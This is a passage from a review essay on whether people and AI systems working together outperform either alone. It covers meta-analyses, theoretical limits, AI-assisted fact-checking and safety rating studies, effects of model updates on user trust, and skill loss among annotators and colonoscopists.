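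Evidence from working analysts is scarcer. The high reuse rate that Banstola and colleagues report doesn't show how often analysts caught their assistant's mistakes. Researchers have built tools to help intelligence analysts with jobs such as working with automatic speech transcripts, where one wrong word can change a recording's apparent meaning. Measuring whether analysts rely on a tool appropriately is harder than building one they like, because the truth about an intelligence question may stay unknown for years.

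A security centre could measure this more easily by planting harmless imitations of known attacks among its ordinary alerts, since real attacks are too rare to wait for. It could then compare how often analysts accept the assistant's report when it wrongly describes an imitation as benign with how often they reject its correct reports.

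## From 2024: pooled evidence on whether the pair beats its better member

Individual experiments gave mixed results on whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Bansal and colleagues, for example, found complementarity, but most of the earlier experiments they reviewed had not shown it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons because many used several displays or measures.

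The experiments had different yardsticks, such as the share of images people classified correctly or the error in a price estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every comparison to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (team's average − baseline's average) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants, and *J* is a correction just below 1 that matters only in small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the team beat the baseline by about 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

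On average, teams did better than the person alone (*g* = +0.64, or 6.4 points in this example) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, or 2.3 points). The 95% confidence interval around −0.23 runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Results varied widely around the average. The team beat its better member in 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured decision accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The baseline also puts the team at a slight disadvantage, because it uses whichever member scored higher, and some of that lead may be luck.

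### Who was stronger alone

The results depended heavily on the type of task and on which party was stronger:

| | Comparisons | *g* against the better party | *g* against the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

(In the second row the person is the better party, so both figures measure the same thing. They differ because they come from separate statistical models.)

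In decision tasks, which include all classification, people choose an option or give a number. In creation tasks, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. Among decision tasks, teams did worse than their better member when there were two labels (−0.53) but not when there were more (+0.11). This may be partly because, with only two labels, a person and an AI who are both wrong always choose the same label, so their error never shows up as a disagreement.

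Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative strength with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the example with 100 cases shows that the pattern can arise without any difference in that skill. Someone who mostly keeps their own answer might accept 10% of the wrong advice and 40% of the right advice when they disagree with the AI (*o* = 0.1, *u* = 0.6). In the original example, where the AI is stronger, the team then scores 58 + 10.8 + 8.8 = 77.6, which is 7.6 more than the person alone but 2.4 less than the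 AI. If the 12 and the 22 are swapped, so that the person gets 80 right alone and the AI 70, the same behaviour gives 58 + 19.8 + 4.8 = 82.6, which is more than either scores alone.

So a person who judges advice equally well in both cases can do worse than a stronger AI alone and better than a weaker one alone. The person also improves more on their own unaided performance with the stronger AI, as in the pooled data. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, so a tendency to stay close to their own answers could have had a large effect.

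*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) finds only a moderate correlation between how well people solve problems alone and how well they work with an AI, which is another reason to doubt that skill at a task and skill at using advice go together. The paper also reports that working with AI improved people's scores by 16 to 24 percentage points, and calls this synergy. But it compares these scores with those of the person alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over that baseline "human augmentation". They originally called it "weak synergy", but changed the name after a reviewer objected that Google and Word also make people better at their work.

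### Explanations, confidence scores and divided work

In the 2024 data, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a statistically significant difference to how the human-AI pair performed against its better member. The effect size (*g*) was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence scores and −0.29 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less effort into these features and more into how people and AI divide the work.

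This evidence is too coarse to settle whether explanations help. The figures come from comparing different experiments, with different tasks and participants, and they group all types of explanation together. Fok and Weld's review suggests that what an explanation lets people verify matters more than whether they get one.

The evidence for dividing the work was also weak. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task in advance, and their average *g* of +0.22 could easily be due to chance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model classified an image if its confidence was higher than the confidence predicted for a person, and passed the rest to people. Together they got 84% right, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features an AI used to assess patients, and accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone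 and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people who edited an AI's summaries produced slightly worse summaries than people who wrote their own.

### Old models, chosen tasks and average accuracy

Few of these experiments used anything like today's language models. Results seemed to improve within the period. The pair's average *g* against its better member was −0.56 in 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in the first half of 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that there was no overall effect in either direction for 2022 and 2023 alone.

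Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only. AI agents now search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, repeating this on a schedule as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams beat people working alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included the AI alone, and in these the team did worse than the better member by 0.35. The apparent progress of 2022 and 2023 therefore did not continue in these newer studies.

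The agents may have missed or misread some studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed studies, it also lags behind the latest models. Still, its findings make it hard to attribute the earlier result to old technology.

The update also found larger gains over the person alone when the AI gave explanations. In the 2024 data, these gains were about the same with explanations (*g* = +0.62) and without them (*g* = +0.65). Explanations could have produced the larger gains in the update without helping people judge the AI's advice. On decision tasks, the AI was on average more accurate than the person, so merely persuading people to follow it would also improve their results. Dividing the work was associated with better results on both measures, but the studies differed in other ways, and the researchers treat the benefit of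 dividing the work as a hypothesis to test.

Another objection, raised by a reviewer in the 2024 paper's *Peer Review Information* (Nature Human Behaviour), is that researchers tend to choose tasks on which AI does well. It has some force, since the AI was stronger in two thirds of the comparisons. If each party had been stronger in half of them, the average would have been roughly (−0.54 + 0.46)/2 = −0.04, or almost no difference. The average of −0.23 therefore depends on which experiments researchers chose to run, and a hospital would learn more from the row of the table that matches its own situation.

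The same reviewer argued that average accuracy is the wrong goal, because organisations keep people involved mainly to catch rare but disastrous errors. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 5 of them each do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error. A person who catches 4 of those 5 but adds 10 ordinary errors lowers accuracy from 95.0% to 94.4%, but also reduces total harm from 545 units to 155, where one unit is the harm done by an ordinary error.

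Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point. They recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are, and they consider the person alone the relevant comparison where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. But the argument holds only if people catch the disastrous errors, and average accuracy cannot show whether they do.

### When complementarity is impossible

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, approach the question mathematically. They divide cases into kinds, such as sharp and blurred photographs. If the person's average error on one kind is *h* and the AI's is *a*, the team's error on that kind is

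*w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *a*,

where *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person's judgement. The team's error on each kind therefore lies somewhere between the person's and the AI's.

Complementarity is therefore impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case. If that party is the AI, the team's error is at least *a* on every kind, so its overall error is at least the AI's. Complementarity is also impossible if the weight never varies, because the team's overall error is then a weighted average of the person's and the AI's, and an average can't be smaller than both. This applies to the person described earlier, who switches to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements.

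Even a sensible, varying weight may not be enough. In Donahue and colleagues' example, doctors and an AI grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and there are two equally common types of patient record. The table shows how many grades they are off by on average:

| | Doctor | AI | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Similar strengths* | | | | |
| Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 25% | 0.51 |
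| Type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 75% | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.53 |
| *Different strengths* | | | | |
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The doctor's average, the AI's average and the weights are the same in both halves. The pair beats the AI alone only in the lower half, where the doctor and the AI differ more from one type to the other.

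In general, if the AI has the lower average error, the team achieves complementarity exactly when

(*H* − *A*) × (average *w*) < Cov(*w*, *a* − *h*).

Here *H* and *A* are the average errors of the person and the AI. The covariance on the right is large if people put more weight on their own judgement where the AI is weak compared with them. The left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both halves of the table, while the right side is 0.100 in the upper half and 0.175 in the lower half. The left side grows with the AI's lead, so as the AI improves, people have to get better at recognising when to give their own judgement more weight. This may partly explain why teams with a stronger AI did badly in the meta-analysis.

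A team can achieve complementarity and still do worse on some patients than a doctor alone. In the lower half of the table, doctors are off by 0.35 grades on type 2 patients when working alone and by 0.46 when using the AI. Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever a team achieves complementarity, performance on at least one kind of case does not improve on the person's alone. If it improved on every kind, the AI would have to be better than the person on every kind, and complementarity would be impossible. This uneven benefit could be unfair if the two types of patient belonged to, say, different ethnic groups.

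These results assume that the team never does better than both of its members on any kind of case. Real teams sometimes do. In Chen, Liao and colleagues' experiment, similar examples sometimes led people to answers that both they and the AI had missed. These limits may therefore not apply to an AI that gives people new evidence.

### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that for tasks with two labels, no simple rule for combining the person's probability with the AI's always works, even if both are calibrated. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse party, which is a very weak requirement. They show that every reliable rule always follows the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

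A made-up example with 100 patients shows what can go wrong:

| Person's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 40 | 20 |
| 30% | 30% | 40 | 5 |

The person and the AI are both calibrated. Of the 50 patients to whom the person assigns a 60% chance of disease, 30 have it, and of the 50 to whom they assign a 30% chance, 15 do. The same is true of the AI. Each alone classifies 65 of the 100 patients correctly.

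Now suppose they settle disagreements by following whoever is more confident. A probability of 30% means 70% confidence that the patient is healthy, which is higher than 60% confidence in disease, so they classify all 20 disputed patients as healthy. All 20 are ill, so the score falls to 55. Averaging the two probabilities gives 45%, which leads to the same result. Someone with a record of past disagreements would know to treat these patients as ill and would get 75 right.

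A calibrated party's confidence matches how often it is right overall, but not necessarily how often it is right when the other party disagrees, so even 95% confidence isn't a safe reason to overrule the other. A party can safely overrule the other when it is completely certain, because every patient to whom a calibrated party gives a 100% probability of disease has the disease. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes, as in Meehl's example of the professor with a broken leg.

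There are two other ways around the theorem. If the parties make their errors independently, combining their judgments can work, as with a jury's majority vote. Otherwise, someone has to collect data on how the two behave together, as algorithms that learn to defer do. The theorem is also a worst-case result, meaning that a rule like averaging must fail in some situations but not necessarily in most.

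People can also look at the case itself, which a rule based only on probabilities can't do. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, allow for this and study how often each party's errors get corrected. If the team keeps any answer both parties agree on, it beats the AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by rejecting its right answers. It beats the person only if the AI corrects more of the person's errors than it introduces. In seven clinical case studies, they found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI leads people to make fewer corrections. They also found that complementarity can persist despite automation bias if the person and the AI tend to make different errors.

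### Opportunity, risk and the ideal gain

Before testing a new interface, researchers can measure how much there is to gain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses two quantities for this. *Opportunity* is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and *risk* is the share where the AI is right and the person is wrong. In the example with 100 cases, opportunity is 12% and risk is 22%.

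An ideal selector would pick the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it. Its accuracy would be the AI's plus the opportunity (80 + 12 = 92), which equals the person's plus the risk (70 + 22 = 92). Its lead over the better of the two, the *ideal gain*, is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, or 12 points in the example. If either is zero, selecting between their answers can't beat the better party, however good the interface is.

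The ideal gain is an upper limit and probably not a realistic target, because it counts lucky guesses. On a task with two labels, someone who tossed a coin for every case would be right on about half of the AI's errors. All of those cases would count as opportunities for improvement, although nobody could know when to use the guess instead of the AI's answer.

### Judging the output of language models

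The next three studies come from AI safety researchers, who care about complementarity because people have to judge what AI systems produce. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their output, and use further ratings to evaluate and monitor the models. Many of these ratings are classifications, such as whether a sentence is accurate, a plan is safe or a model is being deceptive. As the output gets longer and harder to check, raters may need an AI's help. If that help leads them to repeat the AI's errors, training could reward behaviour they should have caught.

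Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for majority votes.

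On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, majority votes were more accurate than the AI (71.3% vs. 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

They then gave raters nine kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Showing only the search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. Accuracy on sentences it had judged wrongly was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance.

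Showing raters evidence without a verdict seems to have reduced one kind of error without increasing the other, which few designs have done. Raters could check a quotation against the sentence, as Fok and Weld would recommend. However, with nine kinds of help compared, one might look good by chance.

When a larger group of raters used this kind of help, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain some of the increase, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, practised raters without help reached 90.3% with the sentences divided the same way. By then the quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

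### A gain of 0.4 points

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* looked for similar gains on a broader set of 1,886 questions about science, facts, long documents and detecting deception. On the questions used to test the combined system, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and majority votes of three people were right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for choosing between them by confidence was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 points more than the AI alone.

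The opportunity for a gain was small, at 8.9% of questions, and the rule captured hardly any of it. GPT-5-mini was about as confident on many wrong answers as on right ones, and on the deception questions its confidence distinguished them no better than chance, so the rules left at least 93% of questions to the AI. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points, so the true gain could be zero. It also used a single model and lay raters, some of whom had to answer graduate-level science questions. Experts would probably have provided more opportunity for a gain.

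People and the AI seemed to have different strengths. In one set of conversations, people were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. The researchers tried to use such differences by having the AI split each question into subtasks and pass the difficult ones to people. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI created subtasks about gardening and none about whether the speaker was being deceptive.

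### Help that removes useful disagreement

Shi and colleagues used 3,957 items from eight sets of safety-related tasks, about twice as many items as either of the other two studies. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, three for each item under each of three conditions. They deliberately chose tasks on which both people and AI make many mistakes, so the results are weak evidence of how much opportunity ordinary tasks offer.

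Without help, the raters' most common answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Opportunity was 12.7% and risk was 15.5%, so ideal selection would have reached 78.0% accuracy. This left far more room for improvement than in the previous study.

In one of the other conditions, raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. The answers were in random order, and the display didn't show Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the item into subtasks and suggested answers to most of them. The last column of the table is a calculation from the other figures:

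| Help | Accuracy on all items | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | 76% to 84% |
| Subtasks | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | 78% to 89% |

Showing raters the candidate answers hardly changed overall accuracy, but they were right on far fewer of the cases the AI got wrong. Opportunity therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even an ideal selector would have reached only about 72% accuracy. These raters answered more like the AI, which made their answers less useful as a check on it.

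Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so some of the differences may come from other differences between raters or sessions rather than from the help. The figures also depend on whether the AI was right when it answered the item separately, not on the advice a rater saw. But the pattern was similar for both kinds of help, and it matches the trade-off in many earlier experiments.

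Offering alternatives didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one on one set of tasks, and 16% on another. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The justification for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or the same features of the item may have misled both the raters and Sonnet.

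The loss also affected errors that oversight exists to catch. When raters checked detailed plans by AI agents, they recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. This weakens the argument that a person with AI help is worth having to catch rare disasters, at least with these kinds of help.

Letting the person and the AI both answer, then choosing between their answers, worked no better. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, model and type of help. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. The AI's stated confidence separated its right and wrong answers only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini.

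Replacing the person with a second AI would have lowered the best achievable accuracy, because Sonnet and Gemini tended to be wrong about the same items. Ideal selection between the two models would have reached 74.9% on the test items. Ideal selection between either model and unaided people would have reached 78% to 79%, even though the people were slightly less accurate than the models.

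## From single sessions to months of use: trust, skill and model updates

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. They found that the typical study lasted a single session, with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Someone who sees 30 cases from an AI that is right 80% of the time sees about six errors, which is hardly enough to learn what kind of case causes them.

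A person who works with a classifier for a year has time to learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong. They may also get so used to its warnings that they stop reading them, or get out of practice at doing the task alone. The developer may also replace the model during that time, and the new version may fail on different cases.

### When a better model makes a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year she learns that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. She doesn't know about these errors, so she may keep accepting its advice on those patients.

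To measure this risk, they define a compatibility score:

*C* = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right).

A score of 1 means that the update adds no new errors. Suppose a bird-identification app is right on all 80 sharp photographs in a set and wrong on all 20 blurred ones. A birdwatcher has learned to accept its answer on the sharp photographs and to identify the blurred ones herself, which she does correctly 70% of the time. Two possible updates would each raise the app's accuracy to 85%:

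| | Old app | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photographs right (of 80) | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Blurred photographs right (of 20) | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| App alone | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Compatibility score | | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Birdwatcher with her old habit | 94 | 94 | 79 |

With the incompatible update, her old habit gives her a lower score than the app would get alone. Noticing the change helps only partly. If she is also right on 70% of the sharp photographs, the best she can do is accept every answer, which scores 85. The old app was less accurate, but its errors were all on blurred photographs, which she could easily recognise. The compatible update does no harm, but she gains nothing from it until she learns that the app now gets some blurred photographs right.

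Bansal and colleagues tested the idea in a game where crowd workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers set the true labels at random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects directly. Workers could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or use a perfect solver and earn nothing. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so to make money, workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

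Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better after an update that added no new errors. When the update did add new errors, they did worse than if they had kept the old AI, because they had to relearn where it failed. The payoffs probably made this effect larger than it would be in many jobs. A worker who knew exactly where the AI failed would earn 3.2 cents per object with the old AI and 3.4 cents with the new one, a small gain compared with the 16 cents that each unexpected error cost.

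Ordinary training can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers on 200 records and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Compatibility, the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The new model that scored 0.40 was still better overall than the old one. These scores may be unusually low, because few real updates involve 25 times as much data.

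Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old model got right).

With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old model got right is penalised twice as heavily as any other error. In the tests, developers could use this penalty to gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility required a larger loss. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user and reports a better balance between accuracy and compatibility on average, although the benefit varied widely. Personalising makes sense because a new error is harmless to someone who never relied on the AI for that kind of case.

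### How trust changes with experience

People also revise their trust in an unchanged model as they watch it succeed and fail. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), by Patricia Kahr and colleagues, participants estimated prison terms for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of either high or low accuracy. People trusted the accurate AI more. Their reported trust in it rose over the 20 cases and their reliance on it did not fall, contrary to what research on algorithm aversion might suggest.

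In a 2024 paper with the same design, Kahr and colleagues found that trust and reliance on earlier cases each predicted both trust and reliance on later ones. A replication gave similar results. Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, early experiences sometimes led people to rely on the AI too much or too little for a while. People also became more tolerant of errors as they got to know a system. Trust can therefore recover after a mistake, though Kahr points out that this isn't always appropriate.

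For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could list its imperfections. Inconsistency disrupted their trust, including the company's frequent attempts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control. This is consistent with updates repeatedly making the experts' knowledge of the system out of date.

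The experts also overrode decisions they knew were correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. This would be under-reliance by most of the measures described earlier, but it seems wrong to call it a mistake, because the experts were pursuing a goal that the system's plans did not fully reflect. The interviews can't show how often this happened or what was lost as a result.

### Beliefs that rarely move

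People learn from experience with an AI only if they change their minds about it when it succeeds or fails. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how often this happens, using data from an earlier experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with 10 cases of each. In every case, people chose whether to use the AI, learned whether it was right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

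The researchers compared these reports with an ideal rule that treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases, often 10. With 10 earlier cases, someone who starts at 70% should rise to 8/11, or 73%, after one success and drop to 7/11, or 64%, after one failure. On average, people moved about half as far as the rule implied.

But the average combines two very different responses. After 67.3% of cases, people did not change their reported belief. When they did change it, they moved about 95% as far as the rule implied. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was surprising, which usually means the AI was wrong if someone expects it to be right 90% of the time.

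Some of the unchanged reports may only mean that people didn't bother to move a slider by three points. Biswas and colleagues accept that their data can't distinguish this from a real failure to learn. Still, participants who never changed their report across 30 cases ended up an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else, although the two groups had started about equally far off.

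Delegating a case to the AI made little difference to whether people learned from the case. They changed their reports after 30% of the cases they delegated and 33% of those they did not. The reanalysis did not test whether changed beliefs led people to delegate differently, which matters more for the team's results.

### Interfaces that respond to trust

An interface could try to correct trust that drifts too high or too low. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason had lay people answer science questions and doctors diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 questions, people gave a first answer, received advice from a simulated AI and then learned the right answer. After each question, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

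How much doctors trusted the AI on one question predicted how much they relied on it for the next. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive interface showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5 and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In between, it showed only the answer and the AI's confidence. After several experiments with the simulated AI, the researchers repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table covers questions on which the person and the model first disagreed:

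| | Same display throughout | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Over-reliance plus under-reliance, trust below 5 or above 8 | 83.5% | 68.2% |

The last row is the most informative. Switching at random would give a score of about 100%, so a fall suggests that people got better at telling good advice from bad. However, each group had only 30 people, and the figures leave out moments when trust was moderate.

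The timing of the explanations seemed to matter as well as their content. Showing supporting reasons on every question helped less and lowered the doctors' accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading explanations stopped taking any of them seriously. A compulsory 10-second pause also helped when trust was high, but a message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

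This design would be difficult to use at work, because few people would rate their trust after every case. The researchers tried to infer trust from how the session had gone so far, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with what people reported. Casting doubt on the AI's answers whenever trust is high could also make the team perform worse if the AI is much more accurate than its user.

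### Skill without the AI

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose the skills they need to take over when automation fails. For someone who works with a classifier, lost skill matters even if the AI never breaks down, because the person relies on their own judgement to catch its errors. In the earlier example with 100 cases, the person is right on 70, and the AI is wrong on 12 of those. Suppose the person loses 7 of their right answers. If the losses are spread evenly across the 70, the AI is still right on most of those cases, and the team's best possible score falls only from 92 to about 91. If all 7 are among the 12 cases the AI gets wrong, the best possible score falls to 85.

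*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) measured how 78 professional annotators performed when they lost AI assistance. The annotators drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. One missed face can identify a person, so the most important measure is *recall*, the share of faces that have a box. *Precision* is the share of boxes that are correct.

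One group worked alone. A second had a "restrained" AI that suggested only faces it was confident about, and a third had a "zealous" AI that also suggested many doubtful ones. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall:

| | No AI | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, AI alone | | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 score, final annotations | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hours per 30-second video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

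Both teams achieved complementarity. The zealous AI performed worse alone but saved more time, because an annotator can delete a false box with two clicks but may have to add a missing one and adjust it in frame after frame. It also led to higher recall than the restrained AI, so some extra false alarms were worthwhile, as with the cockpit alerts described earlier.

After annotating 24 videos over two to three weeks, all three groups annotated 12 more without AI. Former users of the zealous AI were as fast as people who had never had an AI. Former users of the restrained AI were slower than both, mainly because of the less experienced annotators. They also found a smaller share of faces than former users of the zealous AI, mainly because of the more experienced annotators. Xu and colleagues suggest that former users of the restrained AI had got used to its incomplete work and come to see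 it as good enough.

Because one group never had AI, tiredness or harder videos can't easily explain why the restrained group was slower. The evidence for lower recall is weaker because the reported comparison is with the zealous group, whose standards the AI may have raised. The two AIs also used different software to track faces between frames, so they differed in more than how many faces they suggested. The researchers balanced the groups by experience but did not test annotators without AI before introducing it.

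### A month of news headlines

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person judged whether four news items, each with a headline and an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could search the web, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

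Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The paper emphasises this decline, but people judged these items just after using the chatbot. Accuracy at the *start* of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance.

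The difference between these figures suggests that part of the decline was temporary. People may have been tired by the end of the session, or less alert because they had just had help. Almost all of the decline was on fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, but it should have risen if people had merely become readier to call things real.

No group judged news for a month without the chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline the AI caused. Another 38 people started the study but dropped out or failed attention checks. Before the experiment, the researchers had removed the items that the AI misclassified, so agreeing with it was nearly always correct and participants had little reason to practise checking its answers.

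People weren't necessarily aware of any decline. By week 4, 18 of the 67 had gone from doubting the chatbot to believing it had taught them something. One of them complained in week 0 that it cited no sources, but later said it had taught them to compare several credible sources.

### Detection rates in colonoscopy

Evidence from experienced professionals is harder to get. The best-known clinical study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. Once the centres had the AI, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. In examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

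The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But the study was observational and had no comparison centres without AI over the same six months. The patients may have changed. The doctors were also busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate for everyone, or the AI may have only partly made up for a real loss of skill.

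The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to point out adenomas, since three months seems a short time for people so experienced to forget what one looks like. If so, the remedy might be regular days without AI rather than retraining.

Trainees face a different risk, which Wu (2026) calls "never-skilling" in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*. A trainee who has AI help with difficult scans from the start may never get the practice that experienced radiologists have had. Comparing a doctor's performance before and after AI would not reveal this, because a trainee has no earlier skill to lose.

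### Learning from the AI

Working with AI can also teach people when to rely on it and how to do the task better themselves. There is more evidence on the first, although Berger and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly neglected it.

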